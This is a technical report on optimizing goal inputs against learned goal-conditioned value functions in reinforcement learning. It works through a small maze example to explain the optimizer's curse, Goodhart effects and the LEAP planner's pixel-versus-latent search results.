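# Optimizing the goal input to maximize a learned goal-conditioned value function

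## Goal-conditioned value functions and the search for a goal

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that chooses an action based on the state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. Many agents also learn a value function, which predicts how much reward the agent will receive from a given state onward.

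A goal-conditioned agent takes its task as an input. For example, engineers can train a robot arm once to move a box, then specify where the box should go each time they use the arm. The policy and the goal-conditioned value function V(s, g) both take a state s and a goal g as inputs. The value function predicts how well the agent, starting in s, will do at reaching g. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan, et al., 2015) proposed learning a single value function for all states and goals, and showed that it generalizes to goals absent from training. In one test, on a four-room maze, the training goals were all in three of the rooms, and the function still guided the agent to goals in the fourth.

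Since V(s, g) returns a number for any g, a planner can hold the state and the network's weights fixed, vary the goal input g, and keep the goal with the highest output. Planners do this to break a long task into shorter ones or to choose the overall goal. The highest-scoring goal often has an inaccurate score, so this report distinguishes the predicted value, which is the network's output for a goal, from the true value, which is what the agent achieves when given that goal.

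### The common forms of V(s, g)

A small maze will serve as the example throughout.

```
.  .  o  .  .
.  .  #  .  .
.  S  #  G  .
```

Two wall squares (#) block the middle column except for a gap at the top (o), leaving 13 open squares. The agent starts at S and moves one square per step, staying where it is if a wall or the edge blocks it. G is two squares from S in a straight line, but the shortest path between them takes six steps.

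The simplest form of V counts steps. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) gives the agent a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal, so the optimal value is minus the length of the shortest path. Another form gives a reward of 1 on arrival, multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step taken. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) defines the value this way, as the expected discount on arrival. In an environment without randomness, the optimal value is γ^d, where d is the smallest number of steps from s to g. A third form combines the step penalty with the discount.

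*Temporal Difference Models* (Pong, Gu and colleagues, 2018) uses a different measure. It adds a step budget τ to the value function's inputs, and the function predicts the negative of the distance that will remain between agent and goal when the budget runs out. A value of zero means that the agent reaches the goal in time.

| Form | Formula | From S to G | Goal is the agent's own square | Goal out of reach |
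|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus steps | −d | −6 | 0 | −∞ |
| Discount raised to steps | γ^d | 0.53 | 1 | 0 |
| Discounted step penalty | −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ) | −4.69 | 0 | −10 |
| Minus final distance | −(distance left after τ steps) | −2 for τ = 3; 0 for τ = 6 | 0 | minus the distance left |

The numbers assume γ = 0.9 and measure distance as columns plus rows. The last line shows how a short budget makes an agent greedy. With three steps, the agent can do no better than stay against the wall, two squares from G, because walking to the gap would leave it three squares away.

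The forms that count steps, with or without a discount, are interchangeable in principle. Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2025) convert each to a step count in *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, using d = log_γ V for the form γ^d. In practice, this conversion magnifies errors at long range. With γ = 0.9, a goal 50 steps away has a value of about 0.005 and a goal 60 steps away about 0.002, so an error of 0.003 in the network's output is enough to shift the estimate by about ten steps.

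### Hindsight relabeling

An untrained agent almost never reaches its goal, so it learns almost nothing from a reward given only there. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) introduced a way to learn from these failures. If the agent is given goal G but ends up in the top left corner, the training program stores the episode with its original goal. It also stores a copy in which the top left corner replaces G as the goal and the rewards are recomputed, which makes the episode a success. This relabeling is valid because the goal affects what happens only through the agent's choice of actions. On a puzzle in which the agent flips bits in a string to match a target pattern, a standard learner could solve strings of at most 13 bits, while the same learner with relabeling could solve strings of up to 50.

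Later systems mix goals from several sources. *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (Nasiriany, Pong et al., 2019) kept the original goal in 20% of training examples, replaced it with a later state from the same trajectory in 40%, and replaced it with a random state from the agent's memory in the other 40%.

Relabeling only adds goals that are states the agent has reached. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* that this makes learning about experienced goals much more efficient but leaves the agent untrained on goals that only a planner would invent. The network still outputs a value for an invented goal, but no training example has corrected that value.

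### States, images and vectors as goals

In the maze, a goal can be a pair of coordinates. More generally, a goal can describe the whole state or only part of it. For the robot arm of Andrychowicz and colleagues, a goal was the desired position of a box or puck, within some tolerance, and the pose of the arm did not matter.

A goal can also be an image of the desired outcome. If the maze is drawn as 15 pixels, with the agent's square white and all others black, only 13 of the 32,768 possible black-and-white images show a state of the maze. The rest show no agent, more than one agent, or an agent inside the wall. The valid fraction is far smaller for real camera images. Nasiriany and colleagues describe the valid images as a thin surface of few dimensions, called the manifold of valid states, inside the huge space of all possible pixel values. A planner that searches over three subgoals, the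 intermediate goals on the way to a final one, as images of 64 by 64 pixels has more than 10,000 numbers to set. Nearly every setting is an off-manifold goal, one that corresponds to no possible state. The problem is most obvious with images, but it also arises when the goal is a vector of a walking robot's joint angles and position. Only some combinations of these values are possible, and a careless search can place the robot inside an obstacle.

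A goal can lie on the manifold and still be unreachable. If a door locks behind the agent, the room it left is still a valid state, but it is now an infeasible goal because the agent cannot reach it from where it is.

The goal input can also be a learned vector, a short list of numbers that another network produces by compressing the state or image. Compression makes the search smaller but can discard information the policy needs. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) proves that a vector can preserve the value exactly and still merge goals that call for different actions. Adapted to the maze, the paper's example is a vector that records only how many steps away the goal is. From S, the square above and the square to the left both become "1". The value of each is exactly right, but the policy receives the same input for both and can't choose the right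 direction from it. In the paper's experiments with a simulated arm that moves cubes, policies that received vectors learned from value prediction often failed even when an oracle supplied perfect subgoals.

### What the search maximizes

Three quantities pass under the name of a goal's value, and a search behaves very differently depending on which one it maximizes.

**Reachability** is V(s, g) itself, with g free to vary. Its true maximum is trivial because the agent has already reached its current state. In the maze, S scores 1 under the discount form, its neighbors score 0.9, and no goal has a true score higher than that of S. Under the temporal difference model's form, all squares the agent can reach within the budget tie at zero. A search over reachability alone can therefore return the agent's own position, a goal that ties with it, or a mistake. Well-designed planners choose goals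 by some other criterion and use reachability as a constraint.

**Chain feasibility** scores subgoals by how easy they make it to reach a given final goal. When the value is γ^d, a route through a subgoal w scores V(s, w) · V(w, g). The route from S to G through the gap scores 0.729 × 0.729 = 0.53, the same as the direct value, because the gap lies on a shortest path. The route through the bottom left corner takes two extra steps and scores 0.43. With exact optimal values, no route through a subgoal can score higher than the direct value. *Transitive RL* (2025) and *PathBridger* (2026) both express this as V\*(s, g) ≥ V\*(s, w) · V\*(w, g), which is the triangle inequality for travel times rewritten in terms of discounted values.

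Subgoals can still help because the inequality holds for a perfect agent, whereas learned policies tend to be reliable over short distances and poor over long ones. An agent that would push against the wall forever when told to reach G may be able to reach the gap, and then G from there. When a chain's predicted value is higher than the direct prediction, the network has either underestimated the direct route or overestimated one of the links, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

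Every square on a shortest path ties for the highest product, including the agent's own position, S, so a planner could choose S as the subgoal and make no progress. Nasiriany and colleagues avoid this by allowing a fixed number of steps for each link and penalizing the worst shortfall along the chain. With three steps per link, the gap is the only square in the maze that leaves no shortfall on either side.

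Some methods do this search during training. *Transitive RL* updates V(s, g) toward the largest product V(s, w)V(w, g) over intermediate states w. For part of their training, Jeon and Lee instead use a fixed midpoint of a recorded trajectory, because taking the maximum of noisy estimates favors overestimated ones.

**Worth** brings in the task's own reward. In the definition that Zhao and colleagues use, the worth of a goal is

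W(s, g) = R + γ^D · v(s′),

where R is the discounted reward the agent collects on the way, D is the number of steps until it arrives or gives up, s′ is the state in which it ends up, and v is an ordinary value function for whatever the agent does next. Lo, Roice and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models*, work with nearly the same sum for nearby subgoals. They multiply the value at the subgoal by the discounted probability of reaching it, so a subgoal that the agent will probably miss counts for little.

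In this example, the maze has a coin worth 1 in the bottom left corner and a coin worth 10 in the top right, and the episode ends when the agent picks up either. The small coin is one step from S and the large one is five. The small coin has higher reachability, 0.9 against 0.59, but the large coin has higher worth, 6.56 against 1. The gap has no coin, but its worth is also 6.56 because v there reflects the large coin two steps away.

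Only worth measures whether an outcome is good for the agent. Reachability and chain feasibility measure whether the agent can get somewhere, so a pit of lava would score as high on them as a coin at the same distance. Within worth, the goal-conditioned part gives only the probability and delay of arrival, while the reward and v determine how good it is to be there.

In the formula, v applies to the state where the agent ends up, which a planner does not know in advance. Many planners use the goal in its place. This is harmless if the agent reaches the goal, but if the goal is infeasible, the planner scores a state the agent will never reach. Pong and colleagues offer two versions of the calculation that handle this differently. One chooses the goal state with the highest task reward, subject to the condition that the model predicts zero remaining distance. The other has the network predict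 the state the agent will reach when it aims at g, and scores that predicted state.

### Four ways to search

Gradient ascent works here because a neural network is differentiable in its inputs as well as its weights. The planner starts with a guess for g, computes V(s, g), and calculates how that value would change if each number in g rose slightly. It then moves every number a small step in the direction that raises the value, keeping the weights fixed, and repeats until the value stops rising. If the goal input is a pair of coordinates, the guess moves gradually across the maze and can end up inside the wall. If the input is an image, all 15 pixels shift toward shades of gray at once.

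The cross-entropy method needs only the network's outputs. In the version that Nasiriany and colleagues ran on learned vectors, it goes as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 candidate chains of subgoals from a broad bell-shaped distribution.
2. Score each chain with the value function.
3. Keep the best 5% and fit a new, usually narrower, bell-shaped distribution to them.
4. Draw again from the new distribution, for 15 rounds in all.

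In the maze, with a single subgoal and an accurate V, the candidates would converge on the gap. For a simulated four-legged robot that needed 11 subgoals, the same researchers raised the sample to 10,000 chains and the number of rounds to 50, so each plan required scoring half a million candidates. They also compared the method with four gradient-based optimizers on a navigation task with a U-shaped wall. The cross-entropy method found higher-scoring plans, and the agent performed better when it followed them. That comparison covers only one task, where the value function was accurate enough that higher-scoring plans were also better plans.

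Shortest-path search picks subgoals only from states the agent has actually visited, so its remaining errors are in the estimated distances between them. The planner treats these states as points in a graph and uses V to estimate the number of steps between every ordered pair, which makes 156 pairs for the 13 squares of the maze. It deletes or penalizes the long connections, where estimates are least reliable, and then runs Dijkstra's algorithm. The algorithm assigns the start a distance of zero, then repeatedly settles the unsettled point with the smallest total distance so far and updates the totals of that point's neighbors, until it settles the goal. The planner gives the points on the resulting path to the policy as subgoals. Eysenbach and colleagues built their planner on this method, and Opryshko and colleagues apply it to agents that have already been trained. They use a random sample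 of recorded states because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of states. At each step, they give the policy the farthest point on the path that lies within its estimated range.

The fourth method searches for goals during training instead of at decision time. A second network, often called the manager, learns to output a goal directly, and a goal-conditioned policy, the worker, tries to reach it. In *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the manager outputs a new goal state after a fixed number of steps, and the worker pursues it until the next one. Training then shifts the manager toward goals that turned out well. A recent example, *S3* (2026), also uses a manager and a worker. The worker receives reward for ending up close to the goal, and the manager receives the environment's reward plus a bonus term.

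The meaning of "turned out well" depends on the design. In *HIQL* (2023), the manager learns to propose states a fixed number of steps ahead that have the highest V toward the final goal, a form of chain feasibility. It imitates jumps in recorded data, with more weight on those that raised the predicted value most, which ties its proposals to things that happened. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a manager on worth, defined as task reward plus a smaller bonus for novelty. Every eight steps, this manager picks one of eight options in each of eight slots, about 17 million combinations, and a decoder expands the choice into a goal vector of 1,024 numbers. The worker's reward depends only on how closely the worker matches that vector, whatever the vector depicts.

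## Why the highest-scoring goal tends to be a wrongly scored one

A goal can win a search because it is good or because the network overrates it. Write T(g) for the true value of goal g from the current state, P(g) for its predicted value and e(g) for the network's error. Then

P(g) = T(g) + e(g).

Choosing the goal with the largest P favors goals with a large T, as intended, but it also favors goals with a large positive e, even if the network underrates goals as often as it overrates them.

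### Selection for positive error

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in the analysis of business decisions. In one of its examples, two options have the same true value, and each estimate is one unit too high or one unit too low with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high in three cases out of four, and picking the higher estimate then means picking an overestimate. On average, the chosen option's true value is half a unit below its estimate, although neither estimate is biased.

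Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves the general result in two steps. Let w be the goal with the highest predicted value and b the goal with the highest true value. Then

P(w) − T(w) ≥ P(w) − T(b) ≥ P(b) − T(b).

The first step holds because T(b) ≥ T(w), and the second because P(w) ≥ P(b). If the network's error at b averages zero, the right-hand side averages zero, so the winner's average error cannot be negative. That average is strictly positive if errors sometimes put another goal ahead of b. The proof does not require the errors to be independent or to follow a particular distribution.

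How large the overestimate gets depends on how many goals the search compares. Take N goals with the same true value, and let their errors be independent draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner's expected error is then the expected maximum of N such draws, which is 0.85 for three goals and 1.54 for ten. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for larger N:

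expected maximum ≈ (0.2069 · ln ln N + 0.942)⁴.

It gives about 2.5 for 100 goals, 3.2 for 1,000, and 4.7 for half a million, the number of candidates that Nasiriany and colleagues scored for each plan of their four-legged robot. The last figure is only a rough guide, because the cross-entropy method draws later candidates close to earlier winners, so their errors are not independent.

Equal true values are the worst case, because error alone determines which goal scores highest. Such ties are common in goal search, as with the maze squares that tie within a step budget or along a shortest path. The effect shrinks when true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) computed it for three options with evenly spaced true values. With a gap of one standard deviation of the error, picking the highest estimate finds the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.54. With a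 gap of three standard deviations, it finds the best option 98% of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.07. These figures come from their published correction, since a simulation error had made the original ones too small.

Errors that goals share do less damage. If the two errors in the hand-checked example always have the same sign, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, and the average disappointment is zero. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a paper on AI systems that score well without doing their task, notes that an error equal for all candidates doesn't change their ranking. If a value function overrates every goal in the maze by five steps, maximizing it selects the same goals as maximizing a perfect one.

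An overestimated goal can still be the best choice. If all predictions are equally reliable and nothing else distinguishes the goals, the planner should choose the one with the highest score but expect a lower value than that score. Smith and Winkler treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and use Bayes' rule to pull it toward the value expected before measuring. Equally noisy estimates all shrink by the same fraction, so their order stays the same. If some estimates are much noisier than others, they shrink more, which can change the order and cause a planner that uses raw scores to pick the wrong goal.

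### How unreliable predictions win the maximum

Suppose a search compares 100 valid goals with 100 invalid ones. In arbitrary units, every valid goal has a true value of 0 and every invalid goal has a true value of −3. The network's errors have mean 0 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 for valid goals and 3 for invalid ones. The network therefore correctly scores invalid goals lower on average, but its scores for them are less reliable.

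The expected best score in each group is the group's mean plus its standard deviation times the expected maximum of 100 standard normal draws, which is about 2.5. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* sets out this rule. The best valid goal scores about 0 + 1 × 2.5 = 2.5, and the best invalid goal about −3 + 3 × 2.5 = 4.5. An invalid goal scores highest about 95% of the time, with a predicted value of around 4.5 and a true value of −3.

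| Goals of each kind | Expected best valid score | Expected best invalid score | How often an invalid goal wins | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 17% | −0.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 49% | −1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 95% | −2.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.7 | over 99% | −3.0 |

As the planner searches over more goals, the predicted value of the highest-scoring goal rises and its true value falls. The network usually ranks the two goals correctly when there is one of each kind, but with 100 of each, picking a goal at random would give a better true value on average (−1.5) than picking the highest-scoring one.

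The cross-entropy method would also start drifting toward invalid goals in its first round, because it fits its next distribution to the top-scoring 5% of candidates. In a large sample split evenly between valid and invalid goals, these candidates score above about 1.7, and about 58% of them are invalid.

These numbers assume that all 200 errors are independent. A real network usually makes similar errors on similar goals, so 100 invalid images might contain only about ten independent chances of a large mistake. If the same held for the valid goals, the two groups would be about level, as in the table's second row. Correlation delays the problem but doesn't remove it, because a search that covers more of the goal space still finds more independent errors.

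Smith and Winkler's remedy would work perfectly in this example. Since all the variation within each group is error, Bayes' rule would lower the invalid winner's score from 4.5 to −3 and the valid one's from 2.5 to 0. But the planner would have to know which group each goal belongs to and how unreliable the network is on that group. Ben-Haim's general objection to the remedy is that it is unclear where such probability distributions should come from. This objection is especially strong for invented goals, because an agent's records contain no outcomes from which to estimate the network's errors on them.

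### Familiar goals and goals unlike any in training

The example combines two problems that need different remedies. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates them. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people optimize for it. In its regressional form, the measure equals the real aim plus noise, so selecting for the measure also selects for noise. In its extremal form, selection pushes into a region where the measure and the aim are no longer related as they were before. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this difference to the one between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate because behavior can change sharply. The taxonomy's causal and adversarial forms cover cases where someone intervenes in the system or works against the person using the measure, and neither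 is needed to explain a search over a fixed network. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies the same categories to reward models.

Only the regressional form occurs when the search is over the maze's 13 squares and the value function was trained on all of them. The predictions have small errors, so the search tends to pick a square whose value is overestimated. More training data makes these errors smaller.

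Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways for the extremal form to arise, and both have counterparts in the maze. One is a change of regime. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can handle. Suppose the network trains only on goals in the two columns left of the wall. There, the number of steps to a goal always equals the number of columns plus rows, so a network that learns this rule makes no mistakes in training. But the rule gives two steps for G, which is six steps away. G is a valid state, so extrapolation can fail even when every goal is valid.

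The other is an oversimplified model, such as a straight line fitted to a curve over a range where the curve is nearly straight. For example, a very simple network for the 15-pixel maze images could give each pixel a weight and add up the weights of the white pixels. In a valid image, only the agent's pixel is white, so training can make the network correct for every valid goal by setting the weights of the 13 open squares to their exact discounted values from S. But the image in which all 13 open squares are white scores 9.3, the sum of their values, although no goal can be worth more than 1. Training doesn't constrain the weights of the two wall pixels, because no training image has a white pixel there, so the search will turn those pixels white if their initial random weights are positive.

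The same gap exists in larger networks. Training corrects the network only on goals in the data, which are mostly states that the agent has visited. Two networks with the same outputs on all of these goals have the same training error, however much they differ elsewhere. On an off-manifold goal, the output depends on the network's architecture, its initial weights and the side effects of fitting other goals. Relabeling with random states from memory trains the network to treat some goals as far away, but those goals are also real states, so the network is never trained to give a nonsense image a low value. Nasiriany and colleagues therefore expect reasonable predictions only for goals that resemble the training states. Testing the network on held-out recordings does not reveal the problem, because those goals are on the manifold too.

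More dimensions in the goal input give the search more room to exploit errors in the value function. If the search changes each number in the input by at most a small amount h, the predicted value can increase by roughly h times the sum of the absolute slopes, where a slope is the rate at which the prediction changes with one number. Nasiriany and colleagues used 48 by 48 color images in their navigation task, so each goal had 6,912 numbers. If each slope is 0.01 in size and h is 0.01, the prediction can increase by about 0.69, over two-thirds of its full range under the discount form. For a goal given as two coordinates, the same slopes and h allow an increase of about 0.0002. The slopes may well be smaller when there are more inputs. But even if they shrink enough to keep the length of the gradient constant, the possible increase still grows with the square root of the number of inputs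 when the slopes are similar in size.

Few of these directions lead to other valid images. The same researchers compressed each image into 16 numbers. If the manifold has about 16 dimensions, nearly all of the 6,912 independent directions in pixel space lead off it, to images for which no training data has corrected the network's output. When they searched over pixels directly, the planner chose images far outside the manifold.

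### Scores that cannot be true

Sometimes a prediction must be wrong because it is higher than any possible true value. When V is minus a distance or a number of steps, no true value exceeds 0, so an output of +2 is too high by at least 2. Under the discount form the limit is 1, so the all-white image's score of 9.3 is too high by at least 8.3. Knowledge of the environment can lower the limit. In the maze, no route is shorter than the number of columns plus rows between two squares, so a prediction above −2 for the trip from S to G must be wrong.

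Networks can break these limits because their architecture need not enforce them. The value network of Nasiriany and colleagues, for example, has no output function to keep predicted distances from becoming negative. Their planner reduces the problem by searching for chains whose values are close to zero instead of as high as possible, so it penalizes a prediction of +2 as much as one of −2. This removes the advantage of impossible scores, but a false prediction of exactly zero still gets the best possible score.

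Capping the output has a similar weakness. If engineers pass a trained network's output through a function that squeezes it into the permitted range but preserves order, the same goal still scores highest, and the scores no longer reveal the error. A hard cutoff makes every goal scored above the limit tie with the best real goals. Scores above the limit are therefore more useful left visible as a warning, although a score within the limit can also be wrong.

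### When harder optimization still helps

Errors always make the winner's score less trustworthy, but they don't always make harder optimization counterproductive. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how the effect of harder optimization depends on the tails of the error distribution, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. The normal distribution has a light tail, while a distribution in which the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x² has a heavy one.

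They model optimization as picking at random among options whose predicted value exceeds a threshold, and then raise the threshold. Two of their theorems assume that error and true value are independent:

- If the error's tail is light enough (normal errors qualify) and true value has no upper limit, average true value rises without limit along with the threshold.
- If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, average true value ends up back at the level of a random choice. The optimization achieves nothing.

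*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier essay by Thomas and Kwa, explains why the highest-scoring goal tends to be wrongly scored. A high score requires a high true value, a large error or some of each, and most high scores come from whichever combination is most probable. If the true value and the error are both normal with standard deviation 1 and the score is 10, a split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as 10 and 0, because extreme values are so rare under a normal distribution. If both instead have densities proportional to 1/(1 + |x|)³, 10 and 0 is 35 times as likely as 5 and 5. When only the error has such a heavy tail, a high score nearly always comes from a large error.

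The first theorem assumes that the true value has no upper limit, but the reachability forms of V are bounded above. A similar contrast between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors still holds. With standard normal errors, a goal with a true value of 1 is 17 times as likely to score above 3 as a goal with a true value of 0, and about 290 times as likely to score above 6, so a higher threshold separates the two goals better. With errors whose chance of exceeding x is 1/x², the better goal is 2.25 times as likely to score above 3, 1.44 times as likely to score above 6, and only 1.02 times as likely to score above 100, so beyond that threshold the choice between them is practically random.

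When the error is independent of the true value, selecting for a high score never lowers the expected true value below that of a random choice. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* includes the proof as an exercise. Harder optimization can still do harm, because with heavy-tailed errors the average true value may first rise with the score threshold and then fall back toward the level of a random choice. It can end up below that level only if the error depends on the true value, as in the example of valid and invalid goals, where all the errors are normal but their spread is larger where the true value is low. Dependence can also undo the good result for light tails, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. In it, true value follows a standard normal distribution, the error is normal with variance 4 for options with true values between −1 and 1, and the network scores all others exactly.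 The error averages zero at every level of true value and has a light tail. Yet as the threshold rises, average true value approaches 1, the top of the noisy range, instead of growing without limit, because options in that range with large errors far outnumber excellent ones.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption for two particular families of distributions. When true value and error are jointly normal with mean zero, and the true value has the larger variance, the average true value of options scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

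m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is negative if good options tend to have negative errors. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, the average true value is 80% of the threshold, and further optimization keeps paying off. The condition on the variances matters. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the same ratio is −0.25, so each additional point of score costs a quarter of a point of true value. This is what to expect if the network most overrates the goals that the agent is least able to reach.

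Their second family combines a heavy-tailed error with a true value that tends to be small when the error is large. Average true value then falls to its minimum of zero, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Results for the case where error and true value are independent would suggest the opposite, since El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that heavy-tailed errors were the dangerous ones there. Predicting what a search will do therefore requires some knowledge of where the errors occur as well as their tail weight.

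Heavy tails also weaken the common safeguard of keeping the search close to a prior. Planners and trainers often measure departure from the prior with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probabilities. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under the prior have a heavy tail, some distribution has an average score as high as one likes and a divergence as close to zero as one likes. Such a distribution moves a little probability to extremely high scores. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x². Giving 1% probability to scores above 1,000 adds at least 10 to the average, at a divergence of about 0.08. Giving 0.01% to scores above 100,000 also adds at least 10, at a divergence of about 0.001. True value barely changes, since nearly all the probability stays where it was. This is impossible with light-tailed scores, because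 a small divergence permits only a small increase in the average. Limiting the network's output also prevents it, because a bounded score has no heavy tail.

None of these papers measures the errors of a goal-conditioned value function, and their assumptions fit some parts of goal search better than others. Independence is plausible for small errors among familiar goals, but much less plausible across the whole goal space. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects more generally that people worry about Goodhart's law because a measure that works in ordinary circumstances can become unrelated to the aim, or even opposed to it, in others. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of lifeless copies of people. The navigation experiments of Nasiriany and colleagues are consistent with this objection. Higher scores went with better behavior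 when the search covered compressed vectors, but the search over raw pixels performed poorly.

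## Searching over images and latent vectors

Nasiriany and colleagues ran the clearest direct test of a search over goal inputs with their planner, LEAP (Latent Embeddings for Abstracted Planning). LEAP normally searches over short vectors that a second network decodes into images. The researchers also ran an otherwise identical version that searches over the images' pixels, so any difference in results comes from the space searched.

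### How LEAP scores a chain of subgoals

LEAP uses the value function of temporal difference models, which predicts the negative of the distance left between agent and goal after a given number of steps. For three subgoals g₁, g₂ and g₃ on the way to a final goal g, it collects the predictions for all four links in a feasibility vector:

[V(s, g₁, t₁), V(g₁, g₂, t₂), V(g₂, g₃, t₃), V(g₃, g, t₄)]

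Each t is the number of steps allowed for that link, and a perfect chain has four zeros. In the maze, with one subgoal and three steps per link, using the gap as the subgoal gives [0, 0]. Using the top left corner gives [0, −2], because an agent starting there is still two squares from G after three steps.

The planner scores a chain by its largest shortfall, the maximum norm of the vector. Adding up the shortfalls would let good links make up for a bad one. A chain with four links that each fall short by one unit has a total shortfall of 4, while a chain with three perfect links and one that falls short by three units has a total of 3. The sum therefore favors the second chain, although the agent would probably get lost at its weak link. The researchers tried both measures, and the maximum, which favors the first chain, gave better results.

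The subgoals come from a variational autoencoder. Its encoder network compresses an image into a narrow bell-shaped distribution over short vectors, and its decoder network rebuilds the image from a vector drawn from that distribution. The networks are trained to reconstruct images accurately while keeping the vectors for all training images, taken together, close to a standard normal distribution, called the prior. A vector that is likely under the prior should therefore decode to something like a training image, which in this case shows a random state of the environment.

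LEAP looks for the vectors z₁, z₂ and z₃ that minimize

largest shortfall − λ · [log p(z₁) + log p(z₂) + log p(z₃)],

where p is the density of the prior and λ is a weight. For a standard normal prior, −log p(z) is half the squared length of z plus a constant, so the penalty is smallest at the zero vector and grows with the square of the distance from it.

The planner searches with the cross-entropy method described earlier, drawing its first candidates from the prior. Each latent vector has 16 numbers, so a chain of three subgoals requires choosing 48 numbers, compared with 20,736 for three color images of 48 by 48 pixels. The planner decodes the first vector of the best chain into an image and gives it to the policy as its goal for 25 steps. It then plans again with one fewer subgoal.

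### Pixel search against latent search

The two searches were compared on a navigation task. A disc starts inside a U-shaped wall and has 100 steps to reach a point below the wall. If the disc heads straight for the goal, it gets stuck against the bottom of the U, so it first has to move away from the goal.

Searching over latent vectors worked. The decoded subgoals showed the disc at successive points on a route around the wall, and the policy followed them. Searching over pixels did far worse and produced subgoal images that did not match any state of the room.

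The value function gave reasonable predictions for valid goals. The researchers fixed the agent's state and drew heatmaps of the predicted value at every possible goal position. The values generally reflected that the agent couldn't pass through the wall, and the high-value area shrank around the agent as the step budget fell. Because these heatmaps cover only valid goals, an engineer could find nothing wrong with them and still get nonsense when searching over pixels to maximize the same function.

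Nasiriany and colleagues conclude that the pixel planner exploited the value function. This is the likely explanation, but they write only that the meaningless images "may have high value" and do not report the scores. The search, which used 1,000 samples per round to optimize 20,736 numbers, might instead have failed to find high scores and returned noise because it started from noise. That would also produce bad images and a stuck agent.

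### The weight of the penalty

The experiment with the penalty weight λ gives better evidence of over-optimization because its reported results include predicted values. As λ increased, the chosen vectors became more likely under the prior and their predicted values fell, but the agent performed best at an intermediate λ. For navigation the best setting was 0.01, so plans found with a smaller λ had higher predicted values and worse results. This happened even in the latent space, where the search was already much safer than in pixels.

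Too large a weight also does harm, probably because it pulls all subgoals toward the zero vector and so toward one typical image. A random vector of 16 numbers from the prior has a squared length of 16 on average. At λ = 0.1, its penalty is 0.8 higher than the zero vector's, which adds up to 2.4 for a chain of three such vectors, in a room eight units wide. At λ = 0.01, the chain's total penalty is only 0.24 higher.

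The best weight differed by task. For a simulated robot arm that pushes a puck and then moves its hand elsewhere, any weight from 0.0001 to 0.01 worked equally well. For the four-legged robot, 0.1 was best. The researchers also list 0.1 as their setting for navigation, ten times the best value in their sweep, which suggests that the method can work even with a poorly chosen weight.

### How a latent space can still fail

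Even a likely vector can decode to an impossible state, which the penalty on unlikely vectors doesn't prevent. Suppose an autoencoder learned the 15-pixel maze images. Because the decoder is continuous and the prior has no holes, moving smoothly from the vector for one square to the vector for its neighbor must produce images in which both squares are partly gray. Those images match no state, however likely their vectors are. In theory, a variational autoencoder can recover the manifold exactly, a result that Nasiriany and colleagues cite in its favor, but a trained one only approximates it.

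Gaps in the decoder's training data also limit what it can generate. For the four-legged robot, the researchers trained the autoencoder on valid positions with the same orientation and joint angles throughout. This kept contorted poses out of the search, but someone had to know in advance which poses would make useful subgoals. A valid subgoal can still be infeasible, so Zhao and colleagues added a separate feasibility check to LEAP.

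Many agents use goal vectors that have no decoder. Most of the hierarchical agents compared in *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pass subgoals to the policy as 10 learned numbers. If a search or a manager network outputs a new set of 10 numbers, nothing shows which state they represent, or whether they represent one at all. In the design that Hyeon and colleagues study, the vector depends on the agent's current state as well as on the goal. A simple version for the maze would be "one square up", which refers to a different square from each position and to no square from the top row.

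However, *Diffusion Subgoal Planning* also tested HIQL without its goal encoder, and dropping the learned vectors noticeably lowered performance on tasks with many state variables, such as steering a humanoid through a maze.

### Planners that search through learned world models

Much recent work replaces the value function with a latent world model, a network that predicts the next state vector from the current one and an action. The planner scores a plan by how close the predicted final vector is to the vector of the goal image. In the hierarchical versions, one search picks subgoal vectors and a second finds actions that reach them. The score still depends on learned predictions, so the search can still favor plans that score well only because the predictions are wrong.

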